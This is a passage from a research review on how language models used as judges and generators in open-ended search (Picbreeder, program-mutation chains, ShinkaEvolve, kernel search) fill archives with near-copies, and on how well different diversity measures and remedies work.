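The default model closed most of the gap between random choice and people on semantic recall, but only about 3% of the gap on visual coverage and 11% on semantic coverage. It could breed recognisable objects, as instructed, but its archive was hardly more spread out than one produced by random choice. Random archives are also a weak standard for variety, because their low recall suggests that many of their pictures don't resemble anything recognisable.

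The default archives often contained dozens of slight variations on one form. In one archive, foxes and fishbones recurred even among the 100 representatives, which the program had picked to differ from each other.

Earle and colleagues also compare the ancestry of two similar pictures of cars. The human line passes from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The model's line begins with an abstract bird and reaches a car seat in the next picture. The project's interactive page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), lists the titles the model chose along the way, including "Dashboard View", "Vintage Hood Ornament", "Chrome Roadster" and "Chrome Speedster". In this example, the model refined a theme, while people moved between unrelated subjects. The researchers chose the pair, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

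### Random choices and repeated favourites

One possible remedy for repetition is to replace some of the model's breeding choices with random ones. When Earle and colleagues made a quarter of the choices random, visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 and semantic coverage from 0.696 to 0.717, with no loss of recall. With more randomness, recall fell and the pictures became less sharp. A similarly small share of random choices might help other archive searches without requiring extra computation.

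Random breeding had much less effect on which pictures the model branched from. Tree balance was 0.249 when a quarter of the breeding choices were random and 0.275 when all of them were, compared with 0.540 when branching was random as well. The model kept returning to the same pictures in the archive and seldom started from scratch. The archive sample probably reinforces this pattern, since 60 of its 100 pictures are included because of earlier ratings or branching. But the original site also displayed popular pictures, and people still spread their choices more evenly.

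The order of the pictures may also affect which ones the model chooses. In *Evolution & Foundation*, Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026) showed an older model, Gemini 1.5, between 2 and 12 computer-evolved shapes, shuffled them repeatedly and asked which were best. The model tended to choose the earliest images and, with 12, seemed to overlook some of the later ones completely, so the team switched to comparing pairs. In the potion game, Molinaro and colleagues found that three of the five models favoured the first potion on the menu, while people did not. A Picbreeder model has to choose from 15 pictures at each step and from a sample of 100 when it branches. If the top-rated pictures come first in that sample, a bias towards early images would make the model seem to prefer old favourites. Shuffling the sample would show how much of this habit is due to picture order.

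### More memory and the soda cans

Memory could help a model detect when it is repeating itself. Without memory, the model often published duplicates, and visual coverage fell to 0.527. With one earlier step in memory, coverage rose to 0.614, but with two or ten steps the archive became less varied again.

When the model had a memory of ten steps, recall and both kinds of coverage were lower than with random choice. Several of these archives filled up with almost photographic views of soda-can lids from above, which hardly ever appeared in other settings. Earle and colleagues suspect that a longer record of its own choices leads the model to keep pursuing them. In the run shown in *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, every image on the top-rated list was a can lid with the maximum rating of 5. The ratings came from fresh copies of the model that had not bred the lids, so the longer record cannot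 be the whole explanation.

The lids are good pictures, and a judge that rates quality may well score the fiftieth as highly as the first. Earle and colleagues found the same problem with a measure they tried, the average closeness of each picture to its nearest noun. Models without memory kept refining the same form, so they scored best on this measure even though they produced some of the least varied archives.

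Memory of the whole session gave mixed results. Earle and colleagues say diversity was highest in this setting, but visual coverage was 0.595, below the default, and semantic coverage was only 0.001 above it. The setting also added an instruction to explain how the chosen picture differed from the most similar one in the archive, so even the improvement over ten steps may not come from memory.

The memory settings also affect whether the model can still see the archive sample when it publishes. The model receives the sample only at the start of a session, and by the time it publishes, the sample has dropped out of every memory except the longest. In most of these runs, the model therefore had to decide what to add to the archive without being able to look at it, whereas OMNI-EPIC's second judge always received the most similar stored tasks. Some of the repetition may reflect missing information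 more than poor taste. Showing the model the most similar archive pictures when it publishes would test this.

### A thousand personalities

People on Picbreeder had different tastes. One prolific user bred mostly clean, simple shapes, while others preferred insects or faces. Copies of one model are more alike than these users were. Molinaro and colleagues found little variation between repeated runs of the same model in the potion game.

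Earle and colleagues tried to vary the model's tastes by adding one personality trait to its instructions in each session. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,000 traits, such as searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, behaving like a bored teenager, or being a critic who finds everything derivative. They drew each session's trait at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000.

With ten traits, visual coverage did not improve. Each personality could usually find its own earlier work in the archive sample and continue it. One that was searching for terracotta red published many nearly identical red rectangles. With 100 traits, recall matched the human score of 0.089, and visual coverage rose to 0.659, about two thirds of the way from the random-choice score to the human score. With 1,000 traits, visual coverage reached 0.665 and semantic coverage reached 0.734, slightly above the human score of 0.730.

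This last figure does not show that the models matched human variety. The standard error over the six runs was 0.013, several times larger than the lead. More seriously, between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were dense, mostly grey patterns that people cannot interpret. The captioning model still captions each one. If it describes one pattern as feathers and another as a circuit board, the captions lie far apart, and the archive scores as if it contained pictures of both.

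This is a large problem because 101 well-separated captions are enough to set the score, and an archive of 2,000 would contain 200 to 400 such patterns. In principle, the patterns alone could produce the whole result. Random archives scored only 0.692, so ordinary noise does not have this effect. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, which exploit a network's weaknesses, and suspect that many personalities, one after another, shaped them to fit their own preferences. They suggest captioning each pattern several times to see whether its description stays the same. Another simple check would be to remove the patterns and recalculate the score.

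The runs with 100 personalities are better evidence that varied instructions help, because Earle and colleagues report that such patterns were almost absent outside the largest setting. Visual coverage, which is measured without captions, also improved, although unusual patterns can raise it too.

It is also unclear whether 1,000 personalities would keep exploring in a longer run. With 2,000 sessions, each personality was used only about twice, compared with about 200 times in the runs with ten personalities. A personality used twice has little chance to build up its own pictures in the archive and return to them. Earle and colleagues hope that having to work with other personalities' pictures produces bolder changes. If so, the benefit might fade as each personality's own pictures accumulate.

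### The networks behind the pictures

The networks behind Picbreeder's pictures may also be valuable for their internal structure. Kumar and colleagues took the network behind the human-bred skull and trained another network to draw the same image by gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. They then varied one connection at a time in each. Changing a single connection in the human-bred network could open the skull's mouth or make an eye wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the skull. A network whose parts correspond to meaningful features is a better stepping stone, because a random change to it is more likely to produce another sensible picture.

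Earle and colleagues repeated the test on a skull that a model had bred. Most changes left it looking like a skull, but no connection controlled a feature as neatly as in the human version. The result is promising, but it comes from a single skull that is cruder than the human-bred one. Part of the advantage over the trained network could come from using NEAT, regardless of who or what does the selecting. The skull came from runs with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which mostly filled its archives with abstract patterns, so a judge with a poor archive overall can still preserve a useful lineage.

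### How fair is the comparison?

The choice of model matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Pro is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored lower on semantic recall, and its archives often converged on mushroom-like shapes. Runs with the smaller Gemini models drifted towards fine-grained noise, and runs with two open-weight Qwen models collapsed into it completely. Assigning a different Gemini model to each agent also gave lower recall than using 2.5 Pro for all of them. These results are evidence against assuming that a generally stronger model will be a better judge of pictures, though they don't show what current models would do.

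The human figures come from a single archive that probably thousands of people built over several years, and nobody can rerun it to see how much human results vary by chance. Those people could remember earlier visits, browse the whole site and read titles and tags, none of which the models could do. Their sessions also varied in length, which may have mattered because someone who found a promising image by accident could keep going for hundreds of generations. The models, however, had instructions that pointed them towards the kind of objects that raise semantic recall.

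The model runs were also short. Earle and colleagues estimate that a run with full memory and as many pictures as the human archive would cost about $10,000. They consider most of their settings worth running for longer, so it is unclear from the 2,000-session results whether the gap would eventually close or widen.

Earle and colleagues designed the measures to capture what they thought made the human archive special, and they did not have independent raters judge the pictures blind to who had selected them. Their view that the human pictures are bolder and more refined is plausible from the examples, but it is still their own judgment, and they propose user studies to check it.

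### Giving people and models the same choices

Smaller studies avoid some of these problems by giving a person and a model the same candidates. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) evolved simulated soft robots made of blocks that stretch and shrink. The judge, a small version of Google's Gemma 3, compared two robots at a time and chose the one that moved more "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly". Nine students did the same, starting from the same robots and the same 30 pairs. Each student made 600 choices over 20 generations, and they reported noticeable fatigue.

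On the first pairs, the model and the students agreed 43% of the time for "adorably", 62% for "weirdly" and 56% for "solemnly". With 90 choices per word, guessing would usually give between 40% and 60%. Only "weirdly" falls outside that range, and agreement in its three trials varied from 43% to 77%. Even so, both sets of populations became uniform at a similar rate, and some of the robots developed similar tendencies. For "adorably", the model favoured leg-like shapes that seemed to walk, while the students more clearly favoured animal faces and bodies. The similar rates of convergence show that both applied consistent pressure, but not that they selected for the same traits. Each trial had only one student, so the study cannot show how often two people would have agreed. The students also worked in Japanese, while the model's prompt was in English.

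Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, found much better agreement overall, but not on the top-ranked images, which matter most in a search. An artist made 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 abstract line drawings from a program the artist had written, and a small Qwen model ranked the same drawings by comparing every pair. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.80, but they shared none of their top five drawings, about one of their top ten and about nine of their top twenty. Two unrelated rankings would also share one of their top ten on average. The set mixed carefully chosen designs with random ones, many of them messy. The model was evidently good at telling these apart, but much worse at picking the artist's favourites.

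When the artist used the model to guide evolution, the search found some designs worth keeping, including several that looked like butterflies. After several generations, though, it often drifted towards drawings that were too dark and dense, and adding a rule against this to the prompt only partly helped. An embedding-based score was much faster and ranked the drawings about as accurately, but the artist still preferred the model because it responded better to changes in the prompt.

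## How text and program archives fill with near-copies

Archives of text and code also fill with variations on a few themes, as the Picbreeder archives did with foxes and can lids. There are three possible causes. The generator may be able to produce only a limited number of distinct items. Of the 4,000 research ideas that Claude wrote on each topic, only about 5% remained after a program removed duplicates. The judge may also admit near-copies, which make up more of the archive as new ideas become rarer. Finally, the generator may receive items from the archive as examples, so its new items start out close to old ones.

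In a complete system, all three causes act together, so an archive full of near-copies doesn't show which one to fix. Experiments that remove the judge, the archive or both are more informative.

### Three hundred edits in a row

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied a generator with no judge and no archive. They gave a language model a short program and asked for an altered version, then asked it to alter that version, and so on for 300 steps. Every valid program became the next parent, even if it repeated an earlier one. They showed the model only the current program, so it had no record of the earlier ones.

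The programs steered an agent around a grid using actions such as "turn left", tests such as "is there a wall to the right?", and if and while statements. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. To get a skeleton, they kept a program's structure but replaced each specific action, direction, test and logical operator with a general label. Two programs that differ only in which way the agent turns therefore share a skeleton.

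The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The comparison was a traditional mutation method that replaces a random part of the program with random code. Over 300 steps, the random method visited about 270 distinct programs and 143 skeletons per chain, while the median chain from the language model visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of the model's chains visited fewer than 20, so more than 93% of the edits in those chains returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited.

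Most chains found nearly all their new programs in the first 50 to 100 steps. One typical chain then spent the rest of its run alternating between two programs, with each edit undoing the last.

The chains still had possible programs left to try. The medium-sized starting program contains five tests, and each can check for any of four things in any of three directions. Even with the structure fixed, those tests alone allow 12⁵ different programs, or nearly 250,000.

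The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The researchers ran four of the wordings 30 times each, starting from the medium-sized program, and got these average results.

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Include exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
| Make minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Slightly restructure the program | 44 | 16 |
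| Apply a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Many of the 50 wordings asked for small changes, while the random method could replace large parts of a program, so the comparison somewhat favors the random method. Even so, 300 small changes could have added up to a large one, but they mostly cancelled out.

Which wording will work is hard to predict. Two instructions that both asked for structural changes produced 28 and 124 programs from the same small starting program. A single trial is also unreliable evidence of how well a wording works. In the first experiment, the "exploratory" wording produced 162 programs from the medium-sized starting program, far below its later average of 269.

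Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as few as 6 distinct programs in a chain, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on completed a chain without repeating a program. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. However, each combination of model and wording had only one chain, and most of the models were small or older.

### Ideas that return to familiar themes

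Chains of text can settle in the same way. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. Some chains ended in a small set of recurring sentences, while others kept producing new ones, depending partly on the starting sentence and the model's temperature setting. Gurkan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 700 chains that alternated between pictures and descriptions ended in 12 visual themes.

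Unlike these chains, the system tested in *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) was instructed to be original. It starts with a few concepts, such as "anime" and "rabbit", and adds a new one in each generation. GPT-4o turns a selection of the concepts into a prompt for an image generator, and a formula scores the novelty of the prompt and picture by their distance from all earlier ones. The system drops concepts that repeatedly fail to improve on their best novelty score.

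The researchers compared several ways of choosing the new concepts, in runs of 200 generations. They called a run saturated once it reached 95% of its maximum distance from its starting point. They also counted returns, meaning prompts that landed close to an earlier one.

| Source of new concepts | Returns to earlier ideas | Generation of saturation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, any concept | 95% | 25 |
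| GPT-4o, from a list of 3,500 | 72% | 40 |
| Random choice from the list | 48% | 130 |
| The researchers' own sampler | 45% | about 100 |

Returns to earlier ideas are better evidence of repetition than the saturation figures, because a search can stop moving away from its start and still find new ideas at the same distance. Without a list, GPT-4o's proposals were almost always close to ones it had already made, even though the system rewarded novelty.

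### How alike are different models?

Switching between language models added only a little variety in *Artificial Hivemind*, a study by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and measured similarity by comparing embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

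Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another to a thief. For answers that expressed different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

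An archive that uses embeddings to reject duplicates, with a cut-off of 0.8, would treat a fifth to a third of such pairs as copies even though their ideas differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. People also often compare time to a river, so the figure doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared models with people using standard creativity tests. Different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers.

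Answers from different models may be becoming more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked for unusual uses of common objects and compared models from different companies released at around the same time. The average embedding distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. But each embedding covered a whole list of uses, so part of the fall could come from models formatting their lists more similarly. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

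### When the generator sees the archive

Showing the generator examples from the archive could increase repetition by giving it something to imitate, or reduce repetition by indicating what already exists. *QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) tested this with a system that recommends items from a fixed list, such as companies Disney might buy, and gives a reason for each. GPT-5.6 compares each new recommendation with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and adds it if it seems novel. Otherwise, the recommendation replaces its nearest neighbour only if it wins a direct comparison.

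One version of the system included three random archive entries in the generator's prompt, and another included none. The prompt with examples also included an instruction to adapt one of them, combine several or find an angle they didn't cover. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the generator, the examples increased the size of the archive and the average distance between entries in all eight test cases. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the average distance rose in five cases and fell in three. Examples can therefore add variety, at least when the model is capable and is instructed to produce something different. In Picbreeder, by contrast, the model's archive often became more uniform when the model was given a longer record of its own choices.

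*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a population of agents that share an archive, with no judge deciding what enters it. Twenty agents, all running on the same 32-billion-parameter model, start on a grid where they gather food, reproduce and die. They can also write texts and leave them for others to find, edit or destroy. They wrote greetings, lists of food locations, plans for dividing up the territory, a shared wiki and, more rarely, orders and political manifestos.

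Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each new text from 0 to 5 for novelty against all earlier texts in that run, and the researchers averaged five scores per text. The agents never saw the scores, so they could not aim for high ones. "Hello, I'm alive!", written at the start of a run, scored 5, while a reminder to note hazards near food scored 0.4.

Most texts scored 0. In the standard setting, 0.21% scored above 4.2 and another 0.19% scored between 3 and 4.2. When agents could not see earlier texts, only 0.12% scored above 4.2, so seeing the archive was probably not the main cause of the repetition. This comparison is rough because the populations that couldn't see earlier texts lasted longer and wrote a great many texts, so the same number of novel texts would have made up a smaller share.

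Run length also makes it hard to tell whether novelty lasted. Early texts have little to repeat, so short runs tend to have a higher share of novel ones. With plentiful food, 1.06% of texts scored above 4.2, but those populations survived for only 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard setting. New themes could still appear late. After step 2,600 of one run, some agents ordered everyone to report to a command hub, and others answered with manifestos for independence. But near-copies soon followed. Eight steps after a "freedom collaboration manifesto" appeared, a "final" one made much the same points.

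*TerraLingua* treats long lines of descent as evidence that culture was accumulating. In the standard setting, the longest line averaged 175 texts, compared with 51 when agents couldn't see earlier work. This shows that agents reused texts, but not that they added much to them. Gurkan and colleagues' chains each ran for 300 descendants, yet many contained only a handful of structures.

### Why measures of saturation disagree

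The small invented archive below shows how much a program's novelty depends on how it is measured. The archive starts with the first two programs and then gains the other three. The positions stand for embeddings reduced to one dimension, and a new grid cell begins at each whole number. A judge reads each new program and labels it novel or not.

| Program | Position | New cell? | Novel to the judge? | New behaviour? |
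|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| Turn left at a wall, otherwise move forward | 9.0 | – | – | – |
| If there is a wall on the right, move forward; otherwise move forward | 4.5 | yes | yes | no |
| If there is a hazard on the left, move forward; otherwise move forward | 5.5 | yes | no | no |
| Turn right at a wall, otherwise move forward | 9.2 | no | no | yes |

The number of occupied cells doubles from two to four, which suggests an active search, but the average distance between programs falls from 8.0 to about 4.2, which suggests that the programs are becoming more alike. The judge accepts one program as new, although it always moves forward, exactly like the first in the archive. It rejects the only program that makes the agent do something new, which is the one added to the count of distinct behaviours. Conditions that make no difference to the agent's action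 also occur in practice. One of Gurkan and colleagues' starting programs checks for a wall on the right and moves forward either way.

Measures also give conflicting results on real archives. The next table compares the simplest version of QD-Rec with the full one, which adds archive examples and a rule that favours items unlike those already stored. It covers reading suggestions for a researcher at an AI start-up, generated by Sonnet 5, and acquisition suggestions for Disney, generated by Haiku 4.5.

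| | Archive size | Grid cells filled | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, simplest version | 658 | 46% | 0.495 |
| Papers, full version | 789 | 45% | 0.521 |
| Acquisitions, simplest version | 143 | 19% | 0.326 |
| Acquisitions, full version | 262 | 27% | 0.318 |

The larger archive fills no more of the grid for papers, but much more for acquisitions. Even so, its acquisition entries are slightly closer together on average.

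Each measure can mislead in a different way. Archive size grows for as long as the judge keeps admitting items, so it may not reveal saturation at all. Average distance can stay level even when every addition is new, because a new item may be about as far from the others as they are from each other. A grid has a fixed number of cells, and, as with OMNI-EPIC's tasks, new wording can be enough to fill one. For programs, counting distinct behaviours avoids these problems if the tests include situations where the programs would act differently. Stories and research ideas have no such test, and the nearest substitute is a model that labels the main idea of each one.

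### What the remedies achieve

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, with 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach, and another told it to be a poet who avoids clichés. By one measure, the embeddings varied in 43.7 independent directions with the original prompt and 120.2 with the poet prompt.

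The number of ideas hardly changed. To count them, the researchers used the effective number, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones. If pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective number of ideas is 2 when two ideas are equally common and about 1.4 when they split 90–10. It rose from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt and to 3.97 with the instruction to differ from other models, but both increases could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. But the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may be original or merely obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so it is unknown whether the extra variety lowered it.

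Mixing models did not remove the favourite idea either, since river metaphors dominated a pool of answers from 15 models. Much of the remaining variety came from answers that offered several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in such answers. Asking for several options at once may therefore be a simple way to get past a model's first choice.

*PACEvolve* (2026) reports that a program search that doesn't converge in its first few iterations remains in a local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve. Restarting can help a stuck search, but only if the generator then produces different ideas. In Artiles and colleagues' experiments, 59% of the concepts that GPT-4o chose from the list in one run also appeared in its other runs, although the runs began with different concepts. Restarting with the same generator would therefore often lead back to the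 same ideas.

Artiles and colleagues instead replaced GPT-4o as the source of concepts. They trained two small models on concepts taken from a collection of paintings. One estimates how well a set of concepts fits together in a single painting, and the other how likely the set is to belong to a single artist's repertoire. Each ranks 256 candidates, with 1 as the most likely, and the sampler picks the candidate with the highest score:

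0.15 × (256 − rank for fit) − 0.85 × (256 − rank for familiarity)

A combination that ranks first for both fit and familiarity gets a score of −178.5. One that ranks 100th for fit and 250th for familiarity gets 18.3, so the sampler strongly favors the less familiar combination.

The sampler added variety without an obvious loss of quality. In blind comparisons, people rated its pictures as significantly more harmonious than GPT-4o's and about as harmonious as those based on concepts chosen by art students. Ratings of originality did not differ significantly among the three. But the rated pictures came from runs of only ten generations, so they don't show whether quality would hold up over 200. The sampler can also use only the 3,500 concepts on its list and will eventually exhaust them.

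In QD-Rec, showing the generator examples from the archive made a run about 1.3 times as expensive. With Sonnet 5, average quality rose in four of the six model-judged cases and fell in the other two.

More variety does not always produce better results. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) analysed searches in which language models tried to improve solutions to set problems. Frequent small improvements predicted a better final solution, but neither the novelty of the first generation nor average novelty over the run did. A small improvement may look almost identical to its parent, so a filter that rejects every near-copy would also reject some of these improvements.

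## ShinkaEvolve and Kernel Autoresearch: judged novelty combined with measured performance

When a search produces programs instead of stories or research ideas, a computer can run each candidate and measure the result. The language-model judge then only has to decide whether a new program differs enough from earlier ones to be worth running, and the search scores the program by its measured performance. A wrong judgment may waste a run or discard a useful program, but it won't give a bad program a high score.

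*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that divides the work this way. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Language models write programs that choose the circles' positions and sizes, and an exact scorer checks for overlaps and adds up the radii.

### How ShinkaEvolve treats a new program

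1. The system picks a parent from its archive and adds a few other stored programs to the prompt as inspiration.
2. A language model edits the parent, rewrites it, or combines it with another program.
3. The system computes an embedding of the new code and compares it with those of stored programs. If no similarity exceeds 0.95, the program goes straight to step 5.
4. If one does, a second language model judges whether the program is meaningfully different. If not, the system rejects it without running it.
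5. The system runs the program and stores it with its score and any written feedback.

The judge sees only the programs that the embedding check has flagged, so it can only let some of them through. An old algorithm written in unfamiliar-looking code can have a similarity below 0.95 and run without the judge assessing it.

To choose parents, ShinkaEvolve gives each program a weight that depends on its score F and the number of offspring N it already has:

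weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(F − m))) × 1 / (1 + N)

Here m is the median score of the candidate programs, and a program's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose there are only two programs, scoring 2.60 and 2.40. The median is 2.50, so the first factor is 0.73 for the better program and 0.27 for the weaker one. If neither has offspring, these are also their chances of selection. Once the better program has four offspring, its weight falls to 0.73 / 5, or about 0.15, and the weaker program's chance rises to 65%.

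The balance depends on the scale of the scores. Late in a circle-packing run, two programs might score 2.635 and 2.625. The first factor is then 0.51 for one and 0.49 for the other, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on how many offspring each has.

### What the filter and the judge contributed

ShinkaEvolve found a packing with a total of 2.63598 in 150 generations, slightly beating the 2.63586 from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. In ablations on the same problem, rejecting near-copies by embedding alone improved the search substantially, while adding the judge helped only marginally. Lange and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity is a good enough measure of novelty for this purpose. But the judge was GPT-5 nano, a small model, and it could affect only the flagged programs, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger judge with a larger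 role could do.

Weighted parent choice worked best. Hill climbing, which always builds on the best program so far, worked well at first and then levelled off. Restarting from the first program every time did worst, but that version also removed feedback from earlier attempts, which may explain part of its poor result.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tests the same kind of filter and judge in 12 simpler search systems on five problems. The table gives the average best result on two of these problems, with 95% confidence intervals. The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest route through 100 cities.

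| Filter | Circle packing (higher is better) | Route length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 ± 0.08 | 1,719 ± 16 |
| Reject above 0.95 | 2.19 ± 0.38 | 1,777 ± 29 |
| Reject above 0.95 unless the judge objects | 2.33 ± 0.23 | 1,744 ± 46 |
| Reject above 0.8 | 2.34 ± 0.26 | 1,775 ± 17 |
| Reject above 0.8 unless the judge objects | 2.26 ± 0.30 | 1,735 ± 37 |

The filters generally made the programs more varied but didn't reliably improve the best one. The circle-packing results are too uncertain to rank. On the route problem, both filters without a judge made the result about 3% worse, and the judge seemed to reverse more than half of that loss. None of the filters clearly helped on the other three problems.

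The two teams may disagree partly because they measured efficiency differently. Lange and colleagues counted the programs the system ran, so a rejected proposal added almost nothing to the total. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave each search a fixed budget of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, and every rejected proposal used some of them. A filter is more likely to help when running a program takes far more resources than writing one. Some of the rejected programs may also have been small improvements on their parents.

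*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method. The first method requested programs from the model independently and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle packing of the three, so its components may help more on that problem than on others. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the individual differences could also be due to chance.

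### A search for better binary codes

A binary code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, chosen so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. The codes in this search have 2ᵏ codewords of n bits each. The minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ, and a code with a larger d can correct more errors. The public database CodeTables lists the best known d for each n and k.

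Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, adapted ShinkaEvolve to look for codes that beat those records. Their language model often returned the parent program unchanged, much as Gurkan and colleagues had found in long chains of edits. They therefore gave ShinkaEvolve's judge a new prompt telling it to reject nearly unchanged programs before the system runs them.

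An exact calculation then scores the code that each program constructs. A code with a larger d always scores higher. If two codes have the same d, the one with fewer codewords containing exactly d ones scores higher. This tie-break matters because d can rise only in whole steps, and only once no such codewords remain, so reducing their number is a sign of progress.

The judge compares programs, while the archive compares the codes they construct and keeps only one program for each distinct code. The archive therefore catches duplicates that the judge misses, such as two very different programs that construct the same code. But changing one number in a program can produce a new code, and if the judge rejects that program for resembling its parent, the new code goes unnoticed. Seddas and colleagues report no run without the judge, so its contribution here is unknown.

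The search found seven codes that beat the records, and standard modifications of these improved 22 entries in the tables. The maintainer of CodeTables checked and accepted the new codes. The largest gain was at n = 184 and k = 21, where d rose from 69 to 72.

Seddas and colleagues also prompted GPT-6 Astra directly for codes of two sizes. For n = 172 and k = 21, the best code from direct prompting had a minimum distance of 65 and the search reached 66, both above the previous record of 64. For n = 200 and k = 21, both methods reached 77, one more than the record. A strong model with an exact check can therefore achieve some of these gains without an archive or a novelty judge.

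### Kernel Autoresearch and its novelty gate

In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) calculate novelty instead of having a language model judge it. Their system searches for kernels, which are functions that specify how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical method, uses a kernel to make predictions from a few measurements.

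Before submitting code, a coding agent has to state what is new about its kernel and which known kernel is closest. These statements are for researchers to read and do not affect the kernel's score. The system instead evaluates the kernel on fixed sets of points and measures the distance δ between the resulting pattern and that of the nearest known or previously discovered kernel. If δ is below 0.08, the kernel loses points:

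penalty = 0.1 × (0.08 − δ) / 0.08 × (1 − 5g)

Here g is the kernel's fractional improvement over the best existing method, and the last factor stays between 0 and 1. A kernel with a δ of 0.04 loses 0.05 points if it is no better than that method, 0.025 if it is 10% better, and nothing if it is at least 20% better. A near-copy that performs much better can therefore stay, whereas ShinkaEvolve accepts or rejects a near-copy before measuring its performance.

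The penalty applied to only 4 of the 160 scored kernels in the main experiments, and Suwandi and colleagues have not yet run the search without it. Novelty could still have influenced the search, because the measured distance also helps determine a kernel's cell in the archive.

Each kernel also faces a series of tests:

1. The code has to run and produce output of the right shape.
2. The kernel has to pass a numerical test of validity on random inputs. A valid kernel must satisfy a mathematical condition for every possible set of inputs.
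3. The system assembles the kernel from the agent's code by a rule that guarantees validity, provided the code behaves consistently. It checks for consistency too.
4. The system tunes the kernel's settings and scores it on practice tasks. It can now enter the archive.
5. After the search ends, the system picks the one kernel that does best on new validation tasks.
6. That kernel gets a single final test on other tasks that the search has never used.

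A separate experiment showed that test 3 was important. Language models wrote complete kernels without the assembly rule. In one batch, 35 kernels passed the numerical test, but further checks found that 12 of them were invalid. In a second batch, 18 of 31 were invalid. When the prompt also required a proof sketch of validity before the code, only 8 of 37 were invalid. Most of these 8 had a correct argument but faulty code, so a judge that read only the argument would have missed them.

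An ablation compared the full system with a version that generated each proposal independently. The full system had an average prediction error of 0.571, against 0.617 for independent proposals, and had the lower error in 11 of 12 paired comparisons. Independent proposals did no better than a standard kernel, which had an error of 0.612. The independent version lacked the shared archive, feedback from earlier proposals, and novelty screening between proposals, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. The novelty penalty rarely applied elsewhere, so the archive and feedback seem more likely explanations than novelty screening.

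In another version, the agents kept the archive but could only combine existing kernels. The error was 0.618, so letting agents write new kinds of kernel reduced the error about as much as the shared search did.

### In what order should a search check its candidates?

These systems place similar checks in different orders. The best order depends on what each check costs and which errors it misses.

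| Check | Cost | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Very low | Old algorithms in unfamiliar code |
| Language-model judge | One model call | Changes that look important but have no effect |
| Running and scoring | Seconds to a full training run | Lucky scores, and programs that suit only the practice tasks |
| Held-out test | Further runs, normally once per search | Good answers to a poorly chosen problem |

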